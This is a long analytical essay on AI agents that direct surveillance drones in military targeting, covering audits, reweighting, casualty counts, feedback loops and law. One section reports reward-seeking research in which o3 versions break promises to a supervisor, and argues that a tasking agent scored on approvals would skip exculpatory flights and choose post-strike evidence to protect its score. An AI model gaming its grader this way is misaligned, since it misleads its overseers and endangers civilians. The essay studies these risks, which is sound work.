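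Lawyers use the same method to check software that sorts documents for a lawsuit. The software ranks perhaps a million emails by likely relevance, and the lawyers read the ones near the top, then a random sample of the rest. This check is called an elusion test, and the share of the sample that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate.

A low elusion rate can still mean that many relevant items were missed. If the software rejected a million emails and 1% of them are relevant, the lawyers have missed 10,000. If they found another 10,000 among the emails they read, the search caught only half of the relevant emails. Similarly, suppose a target list has 20,000 unchosen site-hours a day and a miss rate of 1%. Nobody saw the contrary evidence in 200 of those hours. If the system's own looks found contrary evidence in another 50 hours, it caught only a fifth of the total. Staff should therefore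 report the share of these hours that the system caught alongside the miss rate.

Audit looks are harder to run than an elusion test. Staff can't go back and observe an afternoon they missed, as they could reread a rejected email, so they have to draw the sample in advance and fly at the chosen times. A lawyer can usually tell whether an email is relevant by reading it, but an analyst may be unsure what an image of a yard shows. An armed group that sees the drone can also hide things from it. The result therefore covers only evidence that the sensor could capture and the analyst could recognise.

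Cloud, air defences and urgent diversions will prevent some audit looks. Staff should report how many looks failed and why. If they replace failed looks with easier ones, the sample is no longer random, and the miss rate applies only to places that are easy to observe. Sixty looks at one town on the same morning provide less information than 60 spread across a region. One day is enough for the calculation, but a full week would be safer because a packing house may be closed on the day of the audit.

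The miss rate is an average, so even if it is low for the whole list, the compound could be one of the few sites where something was missed. But random looks at a single site can be surprisingly effective. Over the three days, the drone was absent for 60 of 72 hours. If farmers came and went for nine hours a day, they were there for 27 of those 60. Three random one-hour looks in those hours would have had an 84% chance of catching them at least once, and would have taken a quarter of the flying time that the staff used to film at night.

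The audit displaces 60 chosen looks a day. Some important images will be lost, as in the wildfire test by Geng and colleagues, and a commander under fire would notice. Five per cent of looks is a small share to give up to learn how much the system misses, but it would be tempting to cancel the audit during the busiest week of a war, when a rushed tasking system is most likely to go wrong.

### Correcting the counts

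Once staff know how likely the system was to look at each place and time, they can adjust what it found. Suppose drones over a district record 90 truck loadings at night and 10 by day in a month. It would seem that loading there is mostly a night-time activity, and perhaps a suspicious one. But the system had a 90% chance of observing any given loading at night and only a 10% chance by day. Survey statisticians have long corrected for this kind of imbalance by dividing the number of finds by the chance of a look:

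night: 90 / 0.90 = 100 loadings

day: 10 / 0.10 = 100 loadings

Loading was equally common by day and by night, but the drones were there more often at night. The daytime estimate is much less certain. If there were 100 loadings in each period, chance would typically move each count by about 3. Dividing by 0.90 makes that an error of about 3 loadings at night, and dividing by 0.10 makes it an error of about 30 by day.

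The method fails where the chance of a look was zero. No drone flew over the compound in the afternoon, so the calculation would be zero divided by zero. Adjusting the night video can't show whether there were no afternoon deliveries or a hundred. Many tasking systems would create this problem all the time, because a program that always takes the highest-ranked looks gives those looks a chance of one and all others a chance of zero. Audit looks also help here, because they give every hour a small chance of being observed.

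Reweighting also goes wrong if the recorded chances are inaccurate. If a scheduler logs a 10% chance of a daytime look but staff divert half of those flights, the true chance is 5%, and 10 finds imply 200 loadings rather than 100. Tip and cue creates a subtler error. If a driver's phone call brings the drone, and he phones only when his truck is ready, the drone is more likely to arrive when there is something to film. Dividing the finds by the average chance of a look would overstate how often trucks load. The calculation has to use the chance of a look given the call, which requires a record of the cue.

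Even with perfect records, reweighting can only correct a rate across many sites or hours. It can help an approver estimate how common night loading is at civilian compounds, but not determine what was in a particular shed.

### Replaying the software's choices

Supporters of automated tasking can argue that its bias is easier to correct than a person's, because software can log its choices and engineers can rerun them. In a replay test, engineers give the system the same inputs with one change and compare the observations it orders. For the compound, they could remove the eleven o'clock call, move it to midday, or add "packing house" to the list of explanations. If a midday call makes the agent film only at midday, its plan depends too heavily on the hour of the tip. Engineers could not test a collection manager this way, because someone who has worked on the case cannot forget how it turned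 out.

A replay uses computing time instead of flying hours, so engineers could run thousands before a system enters service. They would need to keep everything that affected the original decision, including the prompt, the sensor reports available at the time and the exact version of the model. A single replay is unreliable because a language model may give different answers to identical inputs. If the model proposes an afternoon flight in 30 of 100 replays, the original decision to skip the afternoon was partly due to chance, and the engineers should change the instructions until the model proposes the flight nearly every time.

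The argument is strong for diagnosis, provided that the designers record the looks the system rejected as well as those it ordered. A fix to shared software can also reach all its users at once, whereas retraining hundreds of collection managers takes years. In Maven's case, those users could include every US military branch, since Air Force Times reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made it an official programme and pushed all the branches to adopt it by September 2026. But a shared fault can spread just as widely, while human planners tend to make different mistakes from one another.

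Biases can also go uncorrected after they are found. At Minab, commanders reportedly had automated warnings and went ahead anyway. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analysed early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. Replay testing is a different use of software, so this finding does not count directly against it, but it is a reason to ask for measured results before accepting that automated systems correct themselves.

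The main technical limit of a replay is that it can show which look the agent would have ordered, but not what the sensor would have recorded. If the agent in the replay sends a drone to the compound at 3 p.m., the engineers have no video to give it unless another sensor happened to be recording. They can make up a result and continue the test, but the later steps then depend on that result. An approver who learns from a replay that the agent should have sent a drone in the afternoon still has to send one before deciding on the strike.

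## Checking results after a strike and retraining the tasking system

Suppose nobody orders the afternoon flight, and a missile destroys the shed at midnight. Staff then have to establish what the missile hit, whether the shed held rockets, and whether the dead were civilians. Their findings go into the military's records, which engineers may later use to retrain the software that directs the sensors. If the shed was a packing house but staff record it as a rocket store, the mistake can distort the evidence about the next compound.

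### What the cameras show afterwards

*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes how the American-led coalition against Islamic State (ISIS) assessed its strikes in Iraq. Pilots and other officials watched the strike video for signs of civilians, such as a car that drove into view just before impact. If they saw any, the coalition held an internal review of imagery and testimony from the people who had flown the mission. When journalists or monitoring groups reported deaths, the coalition checked its logs for a strike at that time and place, and searched its drone footage and pilot videos. It rejected most of these outside reports, and it did not routinely send investigators to the site, citing security and access.

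US commands still work mainly this way, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations*, which covers 2025. They can use surveillance video, planning data, witnesses, news reports and social media. They count civilian casualties only if the strike "more likely than not" caused them. If ten strikes each had a 40% chance of having killed civilians, the official total would include no deaths from any of them, although about four would be expected to have killed civilians.

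After the strike, the drone that filmed the trucks stays over the compound until two in the morning. Its camera cannot count packers under a collapsed roof, and it has left by the time relatives come to dig for them at dawn. Assessors who trust the target package may also assume any bodies in the yard are fighters, because nothing in the package suggests that anyone else worked there.

The strike produces some new evidence. Suppose a missile sets off further explosions at 70% of rocket stores and at 5% of civilian compounds, where it might hit a fuel tank. The drone would then film no further explosion at 30% of rocket stores and 95% of civilian compounds. If it films none, the likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 95, or about 0.32, and the probability that the compound was military falls from 53% to 26%. An assessor who calculated this would have good reason to reopen the case, but one who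 was already sure about the rockets might conclude that the group had moved them the day before.

### A ground survey in Iraq

Between April 2016 and June 2017, Khan and Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 airstrikes in northern Iraq, soon after ISIS had lost control of them. Their main sample covered three areas of Nineveh Province: the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of eastern Mosul. They went to all 103 sites in these areas that airstrikes had hit under ISIS rule, whether or not anyone had reported a death there. This method also covers strikes that nobody reported, which a list of allegations leaves out.

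Investigators interviewed hundreds of witnesses, dug through debris for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after the strikes. They mapped the houses where ISIS members had lived and checked each reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers. Because the Iraqi air force had bombed the same areas, they gave the coordinates of the strike sites to US Air Force analysts, who compared them with the coalition's strike log.

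| Distance from a strike in the coalition's log | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres | 30 | 6 (20%) | at least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 (23%) | at least 54 |

By either measure, about one strike in five killed civilians. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about one in 157, so the rate on the ground was 31 times the official one.

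The exact multiple is uncertain. With only 30 strikes in the stricter group, sampling error alone means the true rate could be from about 8% to 39%, though even 8% would be 12 times the official figure. The sample may overstate the gap because all three areas were built up, while the official rate covers the whole country, presumably including strikes on open ground. But it may also understate the gap because it left out western Mosul, which may have had the most civilian deaths of the war, and strikes after December 2016, when a rule change let more ground commanders call them in. Qaiyara allows a fairer comparison because the official figures there cover the same town. The coalition had acknowledged one civilian death in or near it and the Iraqi air force none, while Khan and Gopal found that 13 of 40 airstrikes had killed 43 civilians.

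A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a strike harmed nobody. Suppose that one strike in five kills civilians and that word of the deaths reaches the military in a quarter of those cases. The chance that a strike with no report killed civilians is:

(0.20 × 0.75) / (0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80) = 16%

Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby in about half of the strikes that killed civilians. These cases matter most for retraining because the military probably misidentified what it attacked, and an uncorrected record would still list an ISIS target.

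### Ninety-five minutes of video

One strike outside the sample closely resembles the invented case. On 20 September 2015, coalition aircraft destroyed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The coalition posted the video online and described it as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. Its internal report, which Khan and Gopal obtained in part, shows that intelligence had described the houses as an ISIS command centre. The source had apparently confused them with a building next door that ISIS had used briefly and then left.

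Before the strike, a drone had filmed the houses over three days in periods of 15 to 30 minutes, 95 minutes in all. Most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat, when nearly everyone stayed indoors, and women in the city rarely went out anyway for fear of the religious police. According to the report, the footage showed no women or children outside. It showed no weapons either, but according to the report ISIS did not display weapons openly. This reasoning was one-sided because it treated the absence of women as support for the strike but discounted the absence of weapons.

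Within six weeks, after one of Razzo's relatives wrote about the strike in a newspaper, the coalition concluded internally that it had probably killed civilians. It then left the deaths out of its public total, an omission a spokesman later called "an administrative oversight". When Khan and Gopal asked about the strike a year later, a press officer replied that the log had no entry for that date. The eventual investigation found the targeting process sound, but its reviewers could not watch the 95 minutes of video because an equipment error had destroyed it.

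### The military's response and later counts

Two months before *The Uncounted* appeared, the coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, had argued that its critics could not match its detailed assessments and often relied on thin information from doubtful sources. His criticism was fair for reports gathered from abroad, since outsiders cannot see classified video. It is weaker against a survey based on site visits, and the coalition's own records had gaps. Its log placed the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, but a video the coalition had released showed a direct hit. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded US air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would take both views from the air and interviews on the ground. Three weeks after *The Uncounted* was published, the coalition had not responded publicly, according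 to Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017).

More investigations followed. According to The Intercept (2025), a long series of investigations by journalists, campaign groups, think tanks and the military persuaded the Pentagon to spend more on preventing civilian deaths. The DoD Office of Inspector General notes that the 2022 action plan was based on nine official and think-tank studies from 2013 to 2022.

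Recent figures for Yemen show a smaller gap. The Department of War acknowledged that three strikes in April 2025 killed 153 civilians and injured 243. Singh and Ali (2026) report for Reuters that it had counted two deaths from all US operations in 2024. Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, used site visits by the Yemeni group Mwatana for Human Rights to count 208 killed and 341 injured in the 2025 campaign in Yemen, or 36% more deaths than the official count. The difference may shrink, because US Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in February 2026.

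US assessors reviewed the three strikes in Yemen using intelligence, imagery and public sources. They did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the area was contested, but they still acknowledged many deaths. One strike hit a port and another, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), hit a migrant detention centre, and deaths are hard to overlook at either place. All 15 open incidents came from reports by non-governmental organisations, so a strike on a farm that no such group can reach is unlikely to be among them.

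Corrections to casualty counts can take years. The Department of War had admitted that a strike near El Burr, Somalia, in April 2018 killed a woman and a child. After civil society groups supplied information, US Africa Command re-examined the strike video with new methods, conducted more interviews, and added a teenage boy to the count in 2025. Any software trained on the earlier record would have learned from a casualty count that was too low.

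### Fewer people to check

*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose staff do this work, shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and still had nine in July 2026. Officials told Turse that the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as the Minab strike. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and developed an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant could save staff a lot of reading, but they would still need to conduct interviews.

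Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that the department "may not comply" with its own policy. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes this more strongly, as a finding that the Pentagon is violating both the policy and the law. The under secretary for policy told the inspector general that reviews were under way but rejected the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. The Pentagon says all US operations in 2025 followed its best practices for protecting civilians.

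Before Hegseth cut the civilian-protection programme, the Pentagon asked top commanders to choose between a 65% reduction in staff, a small central office and complete elimination. They unanimously objected, according to WNMU-FM's *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (2026). In August, *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reported that anger over civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, part of an effort it had helped to found (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

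### Outcomes known only for some cases

Even a fully staffed office would mostly study places that the military had struck. Statisticians call the resulting difficulty the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) explains it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases that person. The released defendants are not a random sample, because the judge chose them, perhaps for reasons that never entered the record. A program that predicts well for them may therefore predict badly for those kept in jail.

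In the earlier example, 95 of the 1,000 compounds that the staff noticed through a telephone call had trucks loading at night, and 50 of those 95 were rocket stores. Suppose a reckless command struck all 95 and none of the others. The records would then contain no outcomes for the remaining 905 compounds, which would include another 50 rocket stores. Engineers could not use those records to teach a targeting system what a rocket store without night loading looks like.

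Outcomes are also usually harder to establish after a strike than after a bail decision. A court knows whether a defendant turned up, but an assessor may have to guess what was in a ruined shed. If assessors wrongly recorded 15 of the 45 civilian compounds as rocket stores, the records would show 65 military sites out of 95. The system would then estimate that a compound with night loading has a 68% chance of being a military site, when the correct figure is 53%.

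### When a system learns from its own finds

The distortion can grow if the system also uses its records to decide where to look next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem in software that sends police officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. In the paper's model, an urn holds balls of two colours, one for each area of a town. Every day somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn, so the next officer is more likely to go to the same area.

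When the two areas have equal crime, the urn doesn't reliably settle on an even split, because its long-run mixture depends on the starting balls and on luck. When the rates differ slightly, at 10% and 11%, the model eventually sends every officer to the area with 11%. Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with estimates of drug use in two areas of Oakland, California. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols but eventually received all of them.

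A tasking system that always favours the leader would go wrong faster. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of rocket stores, and past searches happen to have produced six finds in one and five in the other. The system makes ten looks a day, each with a 20% chance of a find, and sends them all to the district with more finds. After 30 days, the expected record is:

first district: 6 + (30 × 10 × 0.20) = 66

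second district: 5 + 0 = 5

The second district can never catch up, because no sensor goes there. Other rules do better with the same 300 looks:

| Where the looks go | Expected record after 30 days | First district's share |
|---|---|---|
| All to the district with more finds | 66 to 5 | 93% |
| In proportion to past finds, as in the policing model | 39 to 32 | 55% |
| Half to each district | 36 to 35 | 51% |

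The middle row is an average, and a single month's record could differ widely from it because of early luck. Every find may be genuine under all three rules. An officer who saw a record of 66 to 5 would naturally conclude that the first district had many rockets, and might well ask for more drones there.

Ensign and colleagues found that crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop, because residents can call from places where there are no police, but the patrols in their simulations still did not settle on the correct split. Their remedy was to discard finds from each area in proportion to how often officers visit it. If an area gets 90% of the visits, the software ignores 90% of the crimes that officers discover there. This brought the urn close to the correct split. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the average also came close, though the results remained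 noisy. The remedy works on the same principle as dividing finds by the chance of a look, so it could not correct the results for the second district if the system never went there.

### How far the policing comparison goes

There appears to be no public account of a military retraining a tasking system on its own finds, so applying this result to strikes is an inference. Intercepts and informants could draw sensors to a neglected district, as residents' calls draw patrols, unless the system also selects which radios to monitor. Commanders can also move drones for reasons unrelated to past finds. A strike can destroy what the sensor found, whereas recording a burglary does not leave fewer for later patrols to find. In the example, finds in the first district would fall as its rocket stores disappeared, and a system that gradually reduced the weight of old records might eventually send sensors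 to the second.

The goals also differ. The policing model aims to distribute officers according to the amount of crime, while a commander under rocket fire may reasonably send every drone to the likeliest district. Concentrating the search would then be a mistake only if the district ranked first because drones had searched it more. An armed group could make that mistake worse by moving its rockets to areas where drones seldom fly. The model also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues call one of their most crucial assumptions. A drone crew that mistakes packing houses for rocket stores would violate that assumption, and reweighting the crew's finds would not correct the errors.

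Whether retraining keeps sending sensors back to the same districts also depends on the tasking system's objective. A system rewarded for each find tends to return to districts where it has already found something. A system that maximises information gain is less likely to return to a district it has already observed well, provided that its initial uncertainty about the less-observed districts is well calibrated.

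### Rewarding an agent for approvals

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its behaviour with an automated process, called a grader, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Models trained this way can learn to aim for what the grader will score highly instead of the result the developers wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) tested for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, none of which had safety training.

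The team made two copies of each version of the model and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed the two. Each copy was given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The early version broke the promise 40% of the time when trained to expect a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% when trained to expect one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The training between the two versions had made the model's behavior depend far more on what it expected the grader to reward, although the size of the effect varied across the team's other tests.

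Nobody appears to have run such a test on a tasking agent, and safety training might reduce the effect, so applying the coding results to strikes is again an inference. But the basic incentive is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent scores one point for each target that the approver accepts. The approver accepts 60% of files that show trucks being loaded on three nights, and 70% if the file also has footage from a daytime flight showing no farmers. By the earlier estimates, such a flight would film farmers at about 30 of every 95 compounds, and those cases would be dropped. The agent would therefore score about 57 points per 95 compounds without the flights and about 46 with them, so this scoring rewards it for skipping them. A more useful score would give a point for each compound that the agent correctly labels military or civilian.

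| Average score per compound | Without an afternoon flight | With an afternoon flight |
|---|---|---|
| One point for each approved target | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| One point for each correct label | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The afternoon flight makes the agent right much more often but lowers its score for approvals by a fifth. Training on approvals would therefore tend to teach the agent to propose fewer afternoon flights, even if it had no concept of a grader. An agent that did reason about its grader might also learn which gaps a particular approver asks about and fill only those.

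Ordinary testing could miss this. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues a high score and one that shares its developers' goals behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. If engineers test with a careful approver who always asks about daylight, both models would send the afternoon flight. They might behave differently only with a hurried approver who never asks.

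Scoring the agent by targets that staff "confirm" after the strike would pass on the assessors' mistakes, even though it seems safer. Højmark and colleagues warn that when the grader is flawed, a reward-seeking model pursues what looks correct over what is correct. The problem would be worse if the agent also directed the sensors after the strike, because it would be choosing the evidence for its own score. For example, the agent would benefit more from a drone that left the ruined shed before dawn than from one that stayed to film the relatives, because that footage could keep staff from confirming the target.

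A command could assign surveillance after a strike to a separate team, and score the tasking system only against evidence the system did not choose to collect, such as audit observations or site visits. It would also have to give as much credit for correctly removing a civilian compound from the target list as for correctly identifying a rocket store. Otherwise the system would earn no credit for a flight that finds civilians at a suspected target.

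## Judging responsibility for what was never collected

If the missile kills vegetable packers, their relatives will want to know why no drone flew over the compound in the afternoon. Suppose a tasking agent planned the flights and ranked an afternoon flight too low to schedule it. Nobody falsified the video in the file, and the approver read all the evidence. Whether anyone broke the law depends first on how much a commander has to find out before attacking.

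### The duty to verify a target

The main rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It requires people who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, describes the article as binding customary law. Article 57 also requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians. That duty applies throughout the operation, including the days when staff or software decide where sensors go and the moment when the strike is approved.

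Governments usually read "feasible" as practicable in the circumstances, given both military and humanitarian considerations. A headquarters planning a strike on a fixed building has days, drones and an image archive, so it can feasibly do much more than a platoon under fire, which may have a few seconds and a pair of binoculars. According to Just Security, the headquarters' target data must at a minimum be reasonably current.

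The 1999 NATO bombing of Yugoslavia led to a more specific account of commanders' duty to verify targets. The prosecutor of the ICTY, the United Nations war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, asked a committee whether she had grounds to investigate, and it reported in 2000. The committee called this duty "high but not absolute". It said a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about potential targets, and must direct forces to use available technical means to identify them. Commanders and aircrews keep some discretion over which resources to use and how. The committee was advising a prosecutor, so its report does not bind any court.

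The committee added that a small number of failures does not make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. That is fair to a commander whose errors are scattered, but a high overall success rate can hide failures concentrated in one type of target. For example, a command might strike 1,000 targets, of which 900 are obviously military and 100 are doubtful buildings like the compound. If verification fails at 20 of the doubtful buildings and nowhere else, it has worked in 98% of all cases but failed in 20% of the cases where it was most needed. A tasking agent that never looks for signs of civilian use would tend to produce this pattern of failures.

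### Judging commanders without hindsight

In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic ordered his troops to devastate Finnmark, in northern Norway, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of wanton devastation. He may have been wrong about the military need, but the judges assessed the situation as it appeared to him at the time. Lawyers apply the same principle to targeting and judge commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided.

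The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* follows this principle. Under its July 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that a person or object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates a military objective. The previous edition stated that customary law contained no such presumption. According to Just Security, the American approach also includes a good-faith qualifier, so a reasonable and honest belief that the target is lawful satisfies the obligation.

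None of these rules specifies how probable it must be that a target is lawful. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common idea that the law sets one threshold at which a commander is "certain enough", partly because that idea does not match how forces choose targets. An approver who requires 90% is therefore applying a policy rather than a legal requirement. A 53% probability would be hard to reconcile with NATO's "reasonable certainty", but an approver who has never done the calculation may sincerely believe that three nights of video establish a much higher probability.

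### Whether a look that nobody took was "available"

If the approver told the relatives that no daylight video existed, a lawyer for the families would ask why. If "available" meant only what was already in the file, a command could protect itself by collecting less. The ICTY committee's wording counts against that reading because it refers to available technical means as well as information, and those means include a drone that could have flown.

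Much depends on why the evidence was missing:

| What happened to the afternoon evidence | Was it reasonably available? |
|---|---|
| A satellite image of the farmers was in the archive, but software ranked it too low to show an analyst | Usually yes, because the force already held it |
| A drone was free, but the agent gave an afternoon look a low score | Probably, because the force had the means and the time |
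| Staff sent the only drone to a patrol under fire | Probably not that day, though the approver might have been able to wait |
| A satellite photographed the farmers and its onboard filter discarded the image | Not by the time of approval, but somebody chose the filter |
| Cloud and air defences kept every sensor away | No |

These answers are inferences from general rules, since no court appears to have ruled on an automated ranking. The hardest case is the free drone. A commander could defend the low score by citing the discretion that the ICTY committee allowed, because every ranking leaves something out and the law does not require the best possible plan. That defence is convincing if the afternoon look ranked below something more important. But if it ranked low because the agent's objective rewarded confirmed sightings, nobody weighed the risk to civilians against another use of the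 drone, and it is hard to see what judgement the law should defer to. Moving one of the drone's 12 hours of night filming to the afternoon would also have used no more camera time.

Better software could make the legal duty more demanding. Staff who plan by hand can fairly say they had no time to consider an afternoon flight for each of 500 sites. A command can't say that if its software scores thousands of possible observations a minute, and its log might show a score for the afternoon flight. This gives commanders good reason to examine how the software assigns scores, but also a perverse incentive to keep less detailed logs.

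### Rules on autonomous weapons

The US military has rules for weapons that choose their own targets, but those rules don't cover the software that decides what people see. The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions "in weapon systems". Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and engage targets on its own. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

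A tasking agent that only points cameras does not select or engage targets in this sense. In the compound strike, a person approves the target and a crew fires the missile, so the weapon is not autonomous under the directive, even if software decided where the cameras pointed every time. The agent would not need the senior-level review that the Pentagon applies to autonomous weapons, although it may have influenced the strike more than the missile's guidance system.

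On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and there is no clear public sign of a new version. In July, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last update.

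*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), urges the Pentagon to use the update to cover software that commands weapons. It is unclear whether this would include a tasking agent. The proposed definition still requires an agent to be able to select and engage targets, which leaves out one that only gathers evidence. Elsewhere CSIS would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That would cover an agent that chooses what evidence to collect, but it might also cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. Another Just Security article, from July 2026, argues for tighter definitions without a wholesale overhaul, because people already use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "agentic warfare" interchangeably.

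The presidential memorandum applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, so it covers tasking agents. It requires systems to be reliable and controllable, among other things. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action, and an agent that kept no record of the sensor looks it rejected would have trouble meeting that definition. Reliability means performing as required, so an agent required to find rocket stores could count as reliable even if it filmed only at night. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable at every level, but that clause concerns obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and does not mention verifying targets.

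International talks have a similar limit. A UN expert group has spent years negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons, though the Congressional Research Service notes that there is no agreed international definition of them. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) quotes the version of 18 December 2025, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" to ensure that these weapons comply with international law, including the duty to take precautions. The group's 2026 meetings may have changed the wording. The quoted passage concerned the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons, and a missile that a crew fires at a target chosen by a commander is not such a weapon.

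Governments also disagree on the standard of human involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, compares several versions. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight", while NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". In September 2025, 42 states, not including Australia, advocated "meaningful human control". An approver who carefully read a one-sided file could arguably meet any of these standards, unless a government specified that they also cover how the file was produced.

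Article 57 applies whatever the weapon and whoever or whatever collected the evidence, so it has no such gap. Some lawyers argue that it does not require human judgement, so a machine could satisfy it by verifying targets well. On that view, the missing afternoon matters equally whether an officer or an agent caused it.

### Davidovic's argument

Jovana Davidovic, who studies the ethics of military AI at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks the difference matters a great deal. Her April 2026 paper covers agents built on language models that combine battlefield data, analyse intelligence, manage a battle or task sensors. She notes that there is no public evidence that Anduril's Lattice has a language model at its core, but she expects militaries to increasingly use such agents for this kind of work.

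Her argument starts from what makes these agents useful. They decide for themselves which sensor to use next and when to consult a person. They interpret loosely worded instructions and messy data, divide a goal into smaller goals, and draw on a memory of earlier events. For example, an agent might have recorded that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a certain type of vehicle the last time it encountered one. It could then accept lower confidence, or send a different sensor, without asking a person. In doing so, it would decide how much evidence was enough, which used to be an officer's job.

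Davidovic then proposes a minimum standard for human judgement in targeting. People want this judgement for reasons such as safety, human dignity and being able to hold someone responsible, but they disagree about the form it should take. She argues that, at the very least, a person's judgement must be a key part of the explanation for a strike, and so among the first things anyone would mention when asked why this building was hit. In her view, the main explanations are the intentions behind the mission and the data that identified the target. If an agent interprets the intentions and selects the data, the approver's reasoning no longer explains much. She concludes that reasoning over data an agent has chosen is not human judgement "in any substantive sense".

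Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was near the scene and that the accused owns the same type of gun as the killer used, but leaves out an alibi supported by video. The prosecutor files a murder charge, and months later the accused turns out to be innocent. Davidovic argues that we would explain the mistake by pointing to what the officer included and left out, and that it would hardly matter that the prosecutor wrote the charging papers.

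The comparison fits Minab better than the compound, because the officer already had the alibi, just as satellites had already photographed the school. At the compound, the equivalent would be an officer who never asked where the accused was that night. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors have a duty to learn of evidence favourable to the accused that the police hold, so that they can meet their obligation to disclose it to the defence. When someone else controls the file, that can therefore be a reason to require the decision-maker to ask more questions. But the duty does not cover evidence the police never gathered, which is the harder problem for an approver.

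### Staff have always selected the evidence

A commander might reply that approvers have never chosen their own evidence. Other people chose which white Corolla to follow in Kabul, and other people chose the night flights in the original version of the invented case. If reasoning from evidence that someone else selected is not real judgement, then hardly any modern airstrike has been approved with real judgement.

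Davidovic uses the prosecutor to answer a related objection, that a human still makes the final decision. But the officer in her example is a person, so the comparison shows that selection matters, not that selection by software is worse. She argues separately that language models add a new kind of opacity, because their outputs vary and they interpret the rules meant to constrain them. This makes it difficult, perhaps impossible, to trace a bad outcome to anyone responsible.

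The commander has the better case on accuracy. Human selection failed badly in Kabul, and an officer's account of why he sent a drone at ten o'clock may be a rationalisation. But Davidovic has the stronger argument about responsibility. An inquiry can question the officer, compare his account with his orders and discipline him. It can examine an agent's log, but punishing the agent would make no sense, and the people around it may all have acted as their jobs required.

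### Judgement exercised in advance

People can also make the important decisions before the agent starts work, by testing it, writing the collection requirements and setting its limits. A commander who sets a minefield or launches a homing torpedo already exercises judgement this way. Davidovic accepts that humans do not have to decide every step, but she objects that too much can happen between the person's decision and the result. If an agent keeps revising its smaller goals based on its memory, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's will explain its actions.

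How convincing this is depends on what the person decided. If a commander tells the agent only to "find the rockets", that instruction explains very little about three nights of video, as Davidovic argues. An officer might instead require one daylight look, name farmers and children as signs to check for, and set the probability at which the search ends. If a conventional program enforces those limits, the language model cannot reinterpret them, and the officer's judgement would explain why a drone flew in the afternoon and why the compound came off the list. Davidovic recommends something similar, with some controls on an agent that no language model interprets.

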